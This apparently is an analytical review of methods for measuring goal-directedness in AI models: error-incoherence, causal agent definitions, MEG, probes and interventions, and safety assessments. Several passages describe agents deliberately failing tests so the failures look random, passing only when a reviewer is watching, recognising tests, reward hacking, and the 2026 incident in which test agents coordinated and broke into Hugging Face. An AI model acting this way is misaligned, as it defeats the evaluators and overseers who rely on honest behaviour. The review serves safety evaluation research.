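The researchers also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about cause and effect. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning probably doesn't make errors inconsistent. A model may instead reason longer on an attempt because it is already unsure or having difficulty. An evaluator can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning that another attempt might end differently.

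### Mixed results on model size

The evidence for the hot mess theory itself is weaker. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes, and those mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar difference between easy and hard questions, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard questions.

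In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions. He points out that larger Gemma 3 models' errors were more consistent in four of the five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent in the fifth. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that two of the three main comparisons show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and inconsistent errors.

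However, neither of those comparisons measures the errors of existing language models. The first is Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measures opinion, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including whether a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A large company, for example, might have many goals and still pursue them efficiently.

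The second comparison is the synthetic optimiser. The researchers wrote a program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps towards the minimum of a function of four variables. They trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate it from 20,000 recorded paths. They then had each model generate its own paths from 4,096 starting points, for 2,048 steps.

Larger models ended up closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. Separating these two abilities is useful, but the training paths all led to the correct minimum, so the models had no rival goal to learn. In CoinRun, by contrast, both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels. Here the variance also has a different source, the models' different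 starting points. The models always chose their most probable next step, so a model would follow the same path each time it started from the same point.

RobertM adds that the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about whether a more capable model would pursue the wrong goal. Another commenter thinks the experiment provides some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the open question is how strong that evidence is. Repeating the experiment with training paths that fit two different targets would help answer that question.

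### Averaging several attempts

If errors are inconsistent, averaging several attempts should cancel some of them out. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For a question with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, averaging ten independent answers would reduce the variance to 0.021 and the total error from 0.30 to 0.111. Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, would fall from 0.7 to 0.19.

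Averaging works well for advice or exam questions. It is much less useful when an agent acts in the world, because the agent can't average repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a database. It could still compare several plans before acting, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help.

They also suggest why long sequences of actions might produce scattered results. Small random errors add up unless something corrects them. This is plausible, but consistent errors add up as well, and they can do so faster. Suppose each step adds random noise with a variance of 1, and also a small push of 0.1 in the same wrong direction. After n steps, the variance is n and bias squared is (0.1n)²:

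| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.20 |

As tasks get longer, a slight but steady bias towards a wrong goal would eventually outweigh random error. The experiments instead found that failures became less consistent on longer tasks, which suggests that the tested models had no strong bias of this kind on the tested tasks. This doesn't show that longer tasks must make failures less consistent.

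### Accidents or a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The unit test example shows why this doesn't follow from error-incoherence alone. Suppose two coding agents each pass 7 runs out of 10. The first makes a careless slip in the other three. The second could pass every time but deliberately fails three runs, which it chooses at random so that reviewers will mistake the failures for slips. Both have an error of 0.30 and an error-incoherence of 0.7, because the formula uses only the results, which are identical.

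Variation can also be the best way to pursue a goal. A commenter on RobertM's essay pointed out that good players of many games randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose rock would soon lose to an observant opponent. An evaluator who assumed rock was the correct move would find high variance in a player who randomised perfectly.

RobertM complains that the paper comes close to ruling out deceptive schemers by assumption. One of its authors replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want. This is right if the evaluator measures that outcome. If the second coding agent is trying to delay a project, the length of the delay might be much the same every time, even though the individual test results vary. But the evaluator would have to suspect this goal in order to measure the delay. A schemer that behaves perfectly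 during testing would leave no errors to analyse.

The evaluator can sometimes find a pattern by grouping the runs according to the conditions they ran under, though it is hard to know which conditions to record. If the second agent passes whenever a reviewer is logged in and fails whenever one isn't, its results look inconsistent across all ten runs but are completely consistent within each group.

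Consistency within a run matters too. An agent might pursue one harmful goal through hundreds of steps today and a different one tomorrow. Comparing only the final results would make it look incoherent, but either run could do serious damage. One commenter doubts that such a system would be stable, because an agent that could forget yesterday's goal could also lose track of today's. That may be true over months, but within a single run, an agent can reread its earlier messages and keep to the plan in them.

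Low error-incoherence is equally weak evidence of a wrong goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question makes perfectly consistent errors, as one of the authors conceded. So does a model that has memorised a wrong date. Before interpreting bias as a sign of a goal, the evaluator has to show that the model could have done better, for instance by testing the relevant abilities separately.

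The type of error is also separate from the amount. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its very high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. The author replied that this would still be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to serve the same goal across runs and over time. This answer is reasonable if all failures are about equally harmful. But if 99 failures in 100 are typing errors and the last is an attempt to copy the model to an outside server, the average mostly reflects the typing errors.

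Finally, the conclusion covers only goals that training didn't reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But they expect it to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, since a more capable model will achieve the wrong objective more reliably. They therefore recommend more work on faulty objectives and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want.

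### Finding out why attempts differ

Failures that look equally inconsistent may have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes a model that loses track of an important instruction during a long task, a model that never looks for information it needs, and a model that has all the information but weighs it badly. Its proposed test has two steps:

1. Repeat the important information just before the model makes its decision. If the failure disappears, the model had probably lost track of it.
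2. If the failure remains, prompt the model to look for more information, or give it a tool for doing so. If that solves the problem, the model had failed to investigate.

Failures that persist after both steps are the best candidates for a problem with the model's values. The essay predicts that these will be few and that most inconsistent failures come from losing track, but it reports no tests. The results on blind goal-directedness give the second step some support, since asking computer-using agents to reflect before each action prevented many of their mistakes. A reminder might also change a model's behaviour by revealing what the evaluator cares about, so a model that passes afterwards may only be hiding its preference.

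### What the authors changed

One author accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related. The same author also agreed that some passages had overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another author apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

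The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract that RobertM quoted had "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised the blog post, where they now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They describe the link with longer tasks as the most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and they have added a paragraph on the limits of the framework. The forecast of industrial accidents remains in both documents.

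These changes answer the complaint about terminology but don't settle the dispute about prediction. The author who replied at greatest length expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. RobertM thinks the experiments provide almost no evidence about such systems. The trend with length is consistent enough to extrapolate cautiously, but the trend with model size is too inconsistent because it changes direction with question difficulty and model family.

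### Stronger models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models that can work on much longer tasks. A model can complete longer tasks and still fail inconsistently, though one commenter had already found it absurd to suggest that models were becoming less coherent while the industry was competing to make them stay coherent for longer. If a model used to fail half its runs with an error-incoherence of 0.5, and now fails a twentieth of them with 0.95, it has become much more reliable, but its remaining failures are more scattered.

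A simple calculation suggests how the result might carry over to newer models. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any slip ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of its runs. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%, but on a task with 1,000 steps it will finish about 37%. If slips remain the main cause of failure, newer models that slip a tenth as often should be as inconsistent as older ones on tasks about ten times as long.

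That assumption may no longer hold. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for results on long tasks, which gives models more opportunities to learn a faulty objective. Newer models also stick to an assigned goal much better under pressure, as the investment fund experiments showed. If they pursue a mistakenly learned goal just as persistently, bias could make up a larger share of their errors.

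To find out, someone would have to repeat the measurements on current models, using tasks that those models still sometimes fail. The tasks should include some in which earning the reward differs from doing what the developer wants, because the original experiments left those out. Besides recording whether each run succeeded, the evaluator should record whether failed runs gave the agent extra access, saved it work or hid something from a reviewer. This would help show whether apparently unrelated failures had served the same goal.

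## Checking the goal in new situations and inside the model

A goal can explain everything a system has done so far and still wrongly predict what it will do next. In CoinRun, the agent seemed to be seeking the coin until the experimenters moved it. Evaluators can guard against this mistake by changing the environment and checking whether the behaviour changes as the goal predicts, or by looking for a representation of the goal inside the system and seeing what happens when they alter it.

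### Systems that adapt to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

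Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

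| Chance of going the intended way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese when trying to go right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

In the first row, a mouse with a habit of going right does as well as a mouse that wants the cheese. The two perform differently in the second and third rows. The third row is more demanding because the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so it has to aim away from the cheese to reach it.

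The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese for one trial without warning, even a hungry mouse will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine keeping each change in place over many trials and observing what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled.

### Cutting the links

A mouse that adapts to the ice might want the cheese, or it might just want to be on the right. To find out which, the experimenter can make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by giving the mouse cheese in half the trials wherever it ends up. Once the mouse has learned this, the experimenter changes the ice again. A mouse that wants to be on the right will still compensate for the slipping, but one that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to.

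The experimenter can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, perhaps with a moving belt that carries it to a random side. If the mouse still turns left whenever the cheese is more often on the left, it isn't turning left to get the cheese. It may be turning towards the smell by reflex.

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change, which real systems often don't do. A mouse that never learns to aim away from the cheese on the worst ice may still want the cheese but learn slowly, so the evaluator still has to determine whether a system that fails to adapt lacks the goal or the ability.

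The method has exposed a possible mistake in a safety argument. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender would have no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions if it tried to maximise clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would usually build this model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy of a recommender trained on them. On the causal definition, the recommender would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

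### Policies that can no longer change

Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning is an agent but, awkwardly, the policy it produces usually isn't, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

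Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But it is less helpful to someone assessing a finished product. The CoinRun agent's policy was already fixed when the agent ran past the coin, and an evaluator would need to worry about that policy.

Language models are harder to classify. Their weights stay fixed during a conversation, but they can read about a change and act on it. For example, an evaluator could tell a model navigating a grid that the command "up" will now move it down. If the model still reaches its target, it has adapted to the new consequences of its actions without further training.

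### Objections from the developers of MEG

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the causal definition and MEG, the measure of how well a suspected goal predicts behaviour. In the later paper, MacDermott and colleagues list several faults in the earlier approach:

- It relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, but doesn't define a mechanism. The algorithm finds an agent when someone draws the mouse's situation with mechanisms and finds none when someone draws it without them.
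- It treats the system's utility as one of the variables in the world. On Dennett's view, a utility function is something the observer proposes in order to predict behaviour.
- It says only whether a system is an agent, although goal-directedness seems to come in degrees.
- It is a theoretical procedure, whereas MEG is straightforward to compute, at least in small environments.

The first objection is the most serious, because it means two careful evaluators could get opposite results from the same mouse. The original paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal if the evaluator leaves the cheese out of the model.

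One weakness of MEG is that it measures behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters. In a maze that forks at the start, two mice might both head straight for the cheese from anywhere in the left-hand passage and wander at random in the right-hand one. At the fork, the first mouse goes left and the second goes right. The first gets a high score and the second a score close to zero, although their policies are identical everywhere except the fork.

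MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG in deliberately altered environments might fix this and help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. To make the test fair, an evaluator should choose the utility function before altering the environment. If the evaluator fits a new one to each environment, a mouse that seeks the corner could score highly for seeking cheese in one maze and for seeking corners in the next.

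### Altered grids for a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in altered environments and also examined its internals. The model saw a grid as text and chose one move at a time. They showed it the whole grid because language models did badly when part of it was hidden. Even GPT-5.1 retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. Such errors would have made it hard to tell a weak goal from a lack of skill.

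The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. A standard search algorithm identified the optimal moves for comparison. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and 100% of the time on open grids and 66.6% on maze-like ones.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids in ways that left the task equally hard. They reflected each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the target. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. The swap is the most informative, because a model that had only learned to head for one side, as the CoinRun agent had, would have gone the wrong way. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs.

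These results support the hypothesis that the model was pursuing the target. But the researchers would have missed the model's attraction to useless keys if they had only rotated and reflected the grids, so an evaluator has to try several kinds of change.

### Reading a map from the activations

Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activations. They recorded activations at three of the network's layers, just before the model started reasoning and just after it finished. A probe received these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was the model's own position, the target, a wall or an open space. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

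The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It found 83% to 99% of targets, depending on grid size, but it also mislabelled neighbouring squares as targets. Its estimates of the target's and the model's positions were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls poorly. The activations therefore contained a rough map of the grid that was most reliable about the two most important positions, those of the model and the target.

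A simpler *linear* probe, which can only add up its inputs with different weights, got 39.1% of squares right on 11 × 11 grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. A linear probe that receives coordinates as inputs can only divide each grid into a few regions with straight edges, one for each type of square, so it couldn't reproduce scattered walls however clearly the model encoded them.

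Reasoning made the map harder to read. Accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, and the target's position was among the information that became less clear.

Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best probe overall got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before reasoning and 66.5% from those recorded after it. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning worked better, although the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activations from the overall layout and longer plans towards the next move.

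That 7.3% is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but a probe could also beat random guessing by learning only that routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. A fairer baseline would predict the later moves from the first move and from typical routes.

### Explaining mistakes by what the model represents

A map of this kind could help explain mistakes. Suppose the target is two squares to the right, but the model represents it as to the left. If the model moves left, it is still pursuing the target.

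On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. More than one move is often optimal, so some wrong moves would look right on almost any inaccurate map. The true grid also predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the recovered map did. Among the moves that looked wrong on the recovered map, 61% to 87% were right on the true grid, depending on grid size. The model must often have had information that the probe failed to read.

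The researchers then allowed for blur in the recovered maps by considering up to ten candidate positions for the model and the target, and this explained more of the moves. But if a move counts as right whenever it fits any candidate, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it. A proper test of the explanation would have to compare the recovered maps with equally blurred maps unrelated to the model's activations.

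### From reading to intervening

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether the model uses the information. A heater might have a display that shows the room's temperature while a separate sensor controls the heating. Changing the number on the display wouldn't make the room any warmer. Similarly, a model that has just read a grid may have the target's position in its activations but not use that particular copy to choose its moves.

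Researchers can test whether a model's representation of the target drives its behaviour by changing the represented position. If the model then heads for the new position, going around walls as necessary, the representation drives its behaviour. If the model only moves badly, the change has probably damaged it. Mini and colleagues redirected their maze-solving network in this way by changing a single activation. Arghal and colleagues mention another success, a network trained on the board game Othello whose internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts.

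Their own attempt gave mostly negative results. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the target, so that no move was optimal in both. They recorded the model's activations on one grid and copied them into the model while it worked on the other. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only when the copied activations were at the text of the grid or at the last token before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

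The control shows that copying activations doesn't simply break the model. But copying every layer at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is almost the same as giving it the other answer, so neither isolates a representation of the target. Copying single layers may have failed partly because of where the activations were copied. If they are altered at the end of the prompt, the model can still get the true position from the grid as it reasons. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open challenge.

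### The gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took up this challenge with the same model. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs on a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. The two teams share some members.

They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The *belief–action gap* is the value lost by choosing action a instead of the best action given those beliefs:

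R = max over a′ of E[value of the state a′ leads to] − E[value of the state a leads to]

For example, suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the model believes it is in square A and a 30% chance that it believes it is in square B. Going right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and going up is worth 1 from A and 2 from B. The expected value is then 1.4 for going right and 1.3 for going up. If the model goes up, the gap is 0.1.

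The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the model's location became harder to read. The probe's best guess was within one square of the true location 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. So reasoning seems to have brought the model's choices closer to its preferences without making its representation of its location more accurate.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values were not very accurate. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

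Three documented failures show the gap more directly. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. An evaluator who checked only whether the model knew about the wall would have predicted the wrong move.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the reasoning also stated a decision explicitly, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A monitor that relies on the stated decision would therefore often detect the choice late.

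Finally, they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, and its move followed the borrowed reasoning. Editing its activations during reasoning had only a limited effect. The first result is good evidence that the written reasoning influences the move, but it doesn't show that the text contains a goal, since a borrowed passage might simply indicate a particular move. A better test would be to give the model a borrowed passage about only the target's position and check whether it works out how to get there.

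### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods could establish a system's real goal. They argue that behavioural tests depend on how the evaluator defines the goal and the agent, and that looking inside the model has its own problems.

One problem is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. The paper demonstrates this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial classification tasks. Separate classifiers, given a network's weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task it had learned.

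This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Raw weights are hard to read partly because two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. The grid studies read activations while the model was working, and they recovered information about the target. An evaluator could also run one of the small networks on examples of both tasks to find out which one it had learned.

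Another problem is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, yet it seems to be searching for it. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal. A probe for the goal might then find nothing, though a probe for progress could still work. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could read their model's distance from the target to within about three steps.

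Their central objection is philosophical and rests on Dennett's account, in which several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Xu and Rivera similarly read Dennett as roughly denying that there is an observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system alone. They add that observers who look for intentional behaviour will find it.

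A follower of Dennett can accept most of this and still deny that goals depend only on the observer, because an observer who chooses a description doesn't control whether its predictions come true. Suppose one evaluator thinks that a mouse wants cheese and another thinks that it wants the corner. They agree to test the mouse in ten new mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in opposite directions. To allow for error, each gives the mouse a 90% chance of going the way their hypothesis predicts. If it goes to the corner nine times, the result is about 43 million times as probable under the corner hypothesis as under the cheese hypothesis, whoever does the calculation.

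The same reply works for the mouse that looks for yellow things. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" both describe the mouse well as long as all the cheese is yellow. An experimenter can find out which description predicts better by putting out white cheese and a yellow block. Methods that look for goals also don't always find them. Random movement gets a MEG score of zero, and Orseau and colleagues' method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device.

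Even with this reply, evaluators still choose which outcomes to record and which rival goals to compare, and they can't identify a goal they haven't considered. The reply also helps only if they can create situations in which the rival descriptions disagree. If two goals would lead to different behaviour only after a system had gained control of its own servers, nobody could safely run the experiment.

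Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, with other agents present and without first deciding what a goal is. This is close to what their opponents recommend, since a simulation also puts a system into new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic for long, because people keep finding new uses for language models.

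## Using the results in a safety assessment

A system can pursue an unintended goal only if it is goal-directed, so a low score is evidence against that failure. A high score is harder to interpret, because we would also expect one from an assistant that does its job well.

### After a high score

If a system scores high on goal-directedness, the assessor next has to find out which goal it is pursuing. A coding assistant that seems to be trying to make its tests pass might instead be trying to write a working program or win its reviewer's approval. On most tasks, all three goals lead to the same code.

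An assessor trying to identify an AI system's goal needs tasks on which the possible goals lead to different actions. For example, a coding assistant might be given a faulty test that rejects correct code. If its goal is a working program, it will keep the correct code and report the fault. If its goal is to pass the tests, it will change the code to satisfy the faulty one. If its goal is the reviewer's approval, it might do either, depending on what it predicts the reviewer will notice.

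How much work remains after a high score depends on the measure. MEG scores a system against a particular goal, so the assessor already has a hypothesis to compare with other possible goals. In reward sampling, a high score suggests only that the system optimises for something. GD is measured on a goal that the tester assigned, so a high score isn't evidence that the system has an unintended goal, though it does mean that such a goal would be more dangerous.

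### After a low score

A low score reduces the probability of scheming and of other failures in which a system works around obstacles, at least in situations like the ones tested. It doesn't affect the risk of accidents or misuse. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of serious harm over the next year at 4% from unintended goals, 3% from accidents and 5% from misuse. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats the three as mutually exclusive.) If a low score reduces the chance from unintended goals to 1%, the total falls from 12% to 9%.

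The assessor should ask why a goal-directedness score is low, since the system may be saving effort for a reason or pursuing an outcome that nobody recorded. Low scores from several methods, on varied tasks and with many possible outcomes, are much better evidence of weak goal-directedness than one low score.

The methods differ in what they require and in how they go wrong:

| Method | Question | Access needed | Largest system tried | Main way of misleading |
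|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | How well does a suspected goal predict behaviour? | Records of behaviour, and the environment or a good simulation of it | A policy for a 40-square grid | The evaluator leaves out the outcome that matters |
| Agent-or-device comparison | Does a goal or a fixed rule explain a path better? | Records of behaviour, and a list of possible goals and rules | A simulated triangle in a grid | The real goal isn't on the list |
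| Reward sampling | Does the system resemble others that optimise for random rewards? | The policy or its activations, and the means to train many others | Llama-2-7B | The classifier detects side effects of training |
| GD | How much of its ability does a model use for an assigned goal? | Ordinary use of the model | Commercial models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The evaluator misjudges what the model can do |
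| Error-incoherence | Do failures repeat or scatter? | Many attempts at tasks with known answers | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini | Scattered failures can serve a single goal |
| Altered grids | Does behaviour still serve the goal in a new situation? | Control of the environment | GPT-OSS-20B | A system may fail to adapt because it lacks the ability |
| Probes and interventions | Does the model represent the goal and act on it? | The model's internal activations | GPT-OSS-20B | A probe finds information that the model doesn't use |

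None of these systems is nearly as capable as the best models of late 2026. Newer models may also be harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This is a particular problem for measuring GD, which requires knowing what the model can do.

### An invented example

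Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an assessor's estimate. As an invented example, suppose the assessor starts with a 30% probability that a system pursues an unintended goal, and a test flags 80% of systems that pursue such a goal and 10% of systems that don't.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have an unintended goal and 700 would not:

| | Unintended goal | No unintended goal | Total |
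|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | 690 |

If the test doesn't flag the system, the probability of an unintended goal falls to 60/690, or 8.7%. If it does, the probability rises to 240/310, or 77%. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, but nearly a quarter of flagged systems would have no unintended goal.

A second negative result from an equally good, independent test would reduce the probability from 8.7% to 2.1%. But a second test that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds no evidence, so ten variations on one test may provide little more evidence than the one test.

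The assessor also has to estimate the 80% detection rate. One way is to train systems to have known unintended goals (*model organisms*) and count how many the test flags. If it flags 8 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the probability of an unintended goal after a negative result would then range from about 21% to 1%. Deliberately trained goals may also be easier to detect than goals that arise by accident.

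### When a system recognises the test

Now suppose that systems with unintended goals recognise the test half the time, and behave perfectly whenever they do. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. The test now misses 180 of the 300 systems instead of 60, so the probability after a negative result is

180 / (180 + 630) = 22%

The assessor started at 30%, so the test provided very little reassurance. An assessor who didn't know about the recognition would still report 8.7%.

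This is a realistic concern. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced language models can often tell tests from ordinary use, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. Recognition varies with the model and with how realistic the test is, so the evidence doesn't give assessors a single rate to use in the calculation.

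A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also behave worse, for example by cheating because it thinks only its score matters. An assessor can look for both effects by comparing test results with records of real use and by varying how realistic the tests are. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the tests become more realistic, the assessor should put less weight on good results from the artificial ones.

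### What developers test for

Xu and Rivera proposed adding goal-directedness to the evaluations that developers run on potentially dangerous models, such as those in the higher-risk categories of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They stressed that reliable goal-directedness evaluations would need substantial further research.

It isn't clear that any developer has taken up the proposal. Developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closer, because it includes a threshold for *instrumental reasoning*, a model's ability to work out how to get around human control. The threshold still doesn't measure whether the model is trying to do so.

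System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, often describe tests for particular bad acts, such as deceiving a user, sabotaging a project or cheating on a coding task. These tests are easier to run and explain than a general measure of goal-directedness, and a model that fails one has a problem whatever its goal. But they can miss a goal that would lead to a bad act nobody tested for.

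Developers sometimes make claims about their models' goals. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic said it was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The measures in the table could help to check claims like this.

Outside evaluators have also concentrated on capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. It had access to the model for ten business days and asked mainly whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) explicitly did not try to assess the model's alignment.

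In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data for the review. An outside assessor with similar access could apply more of the methods in the table than one who can only prompt a model.

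METR collects evidence about what agents attempt. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales. *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and *deceptiveness* is what it did to conceal this. These ratings describe acts, and the same act can serve different goals. An agent that breaks out of its test environment might be looking for an answer key or trying to escape human control.

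### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out what the agents were aiming at. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days.

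The test told each agent to break into a target program by using one specified weakness. According to the benchmark's paper, an estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited this way. Although nobody planned it, these impossible tasks separated two goals, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. An agent that wants to do the task as instructed can only report that it is impossible, while one that wants a passing score has a reason to look for another way to get it. Many of the tested agents did look for another way.

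About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were mostly or entirely GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about the *scorer*, the program that would grade their work. The researchers relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

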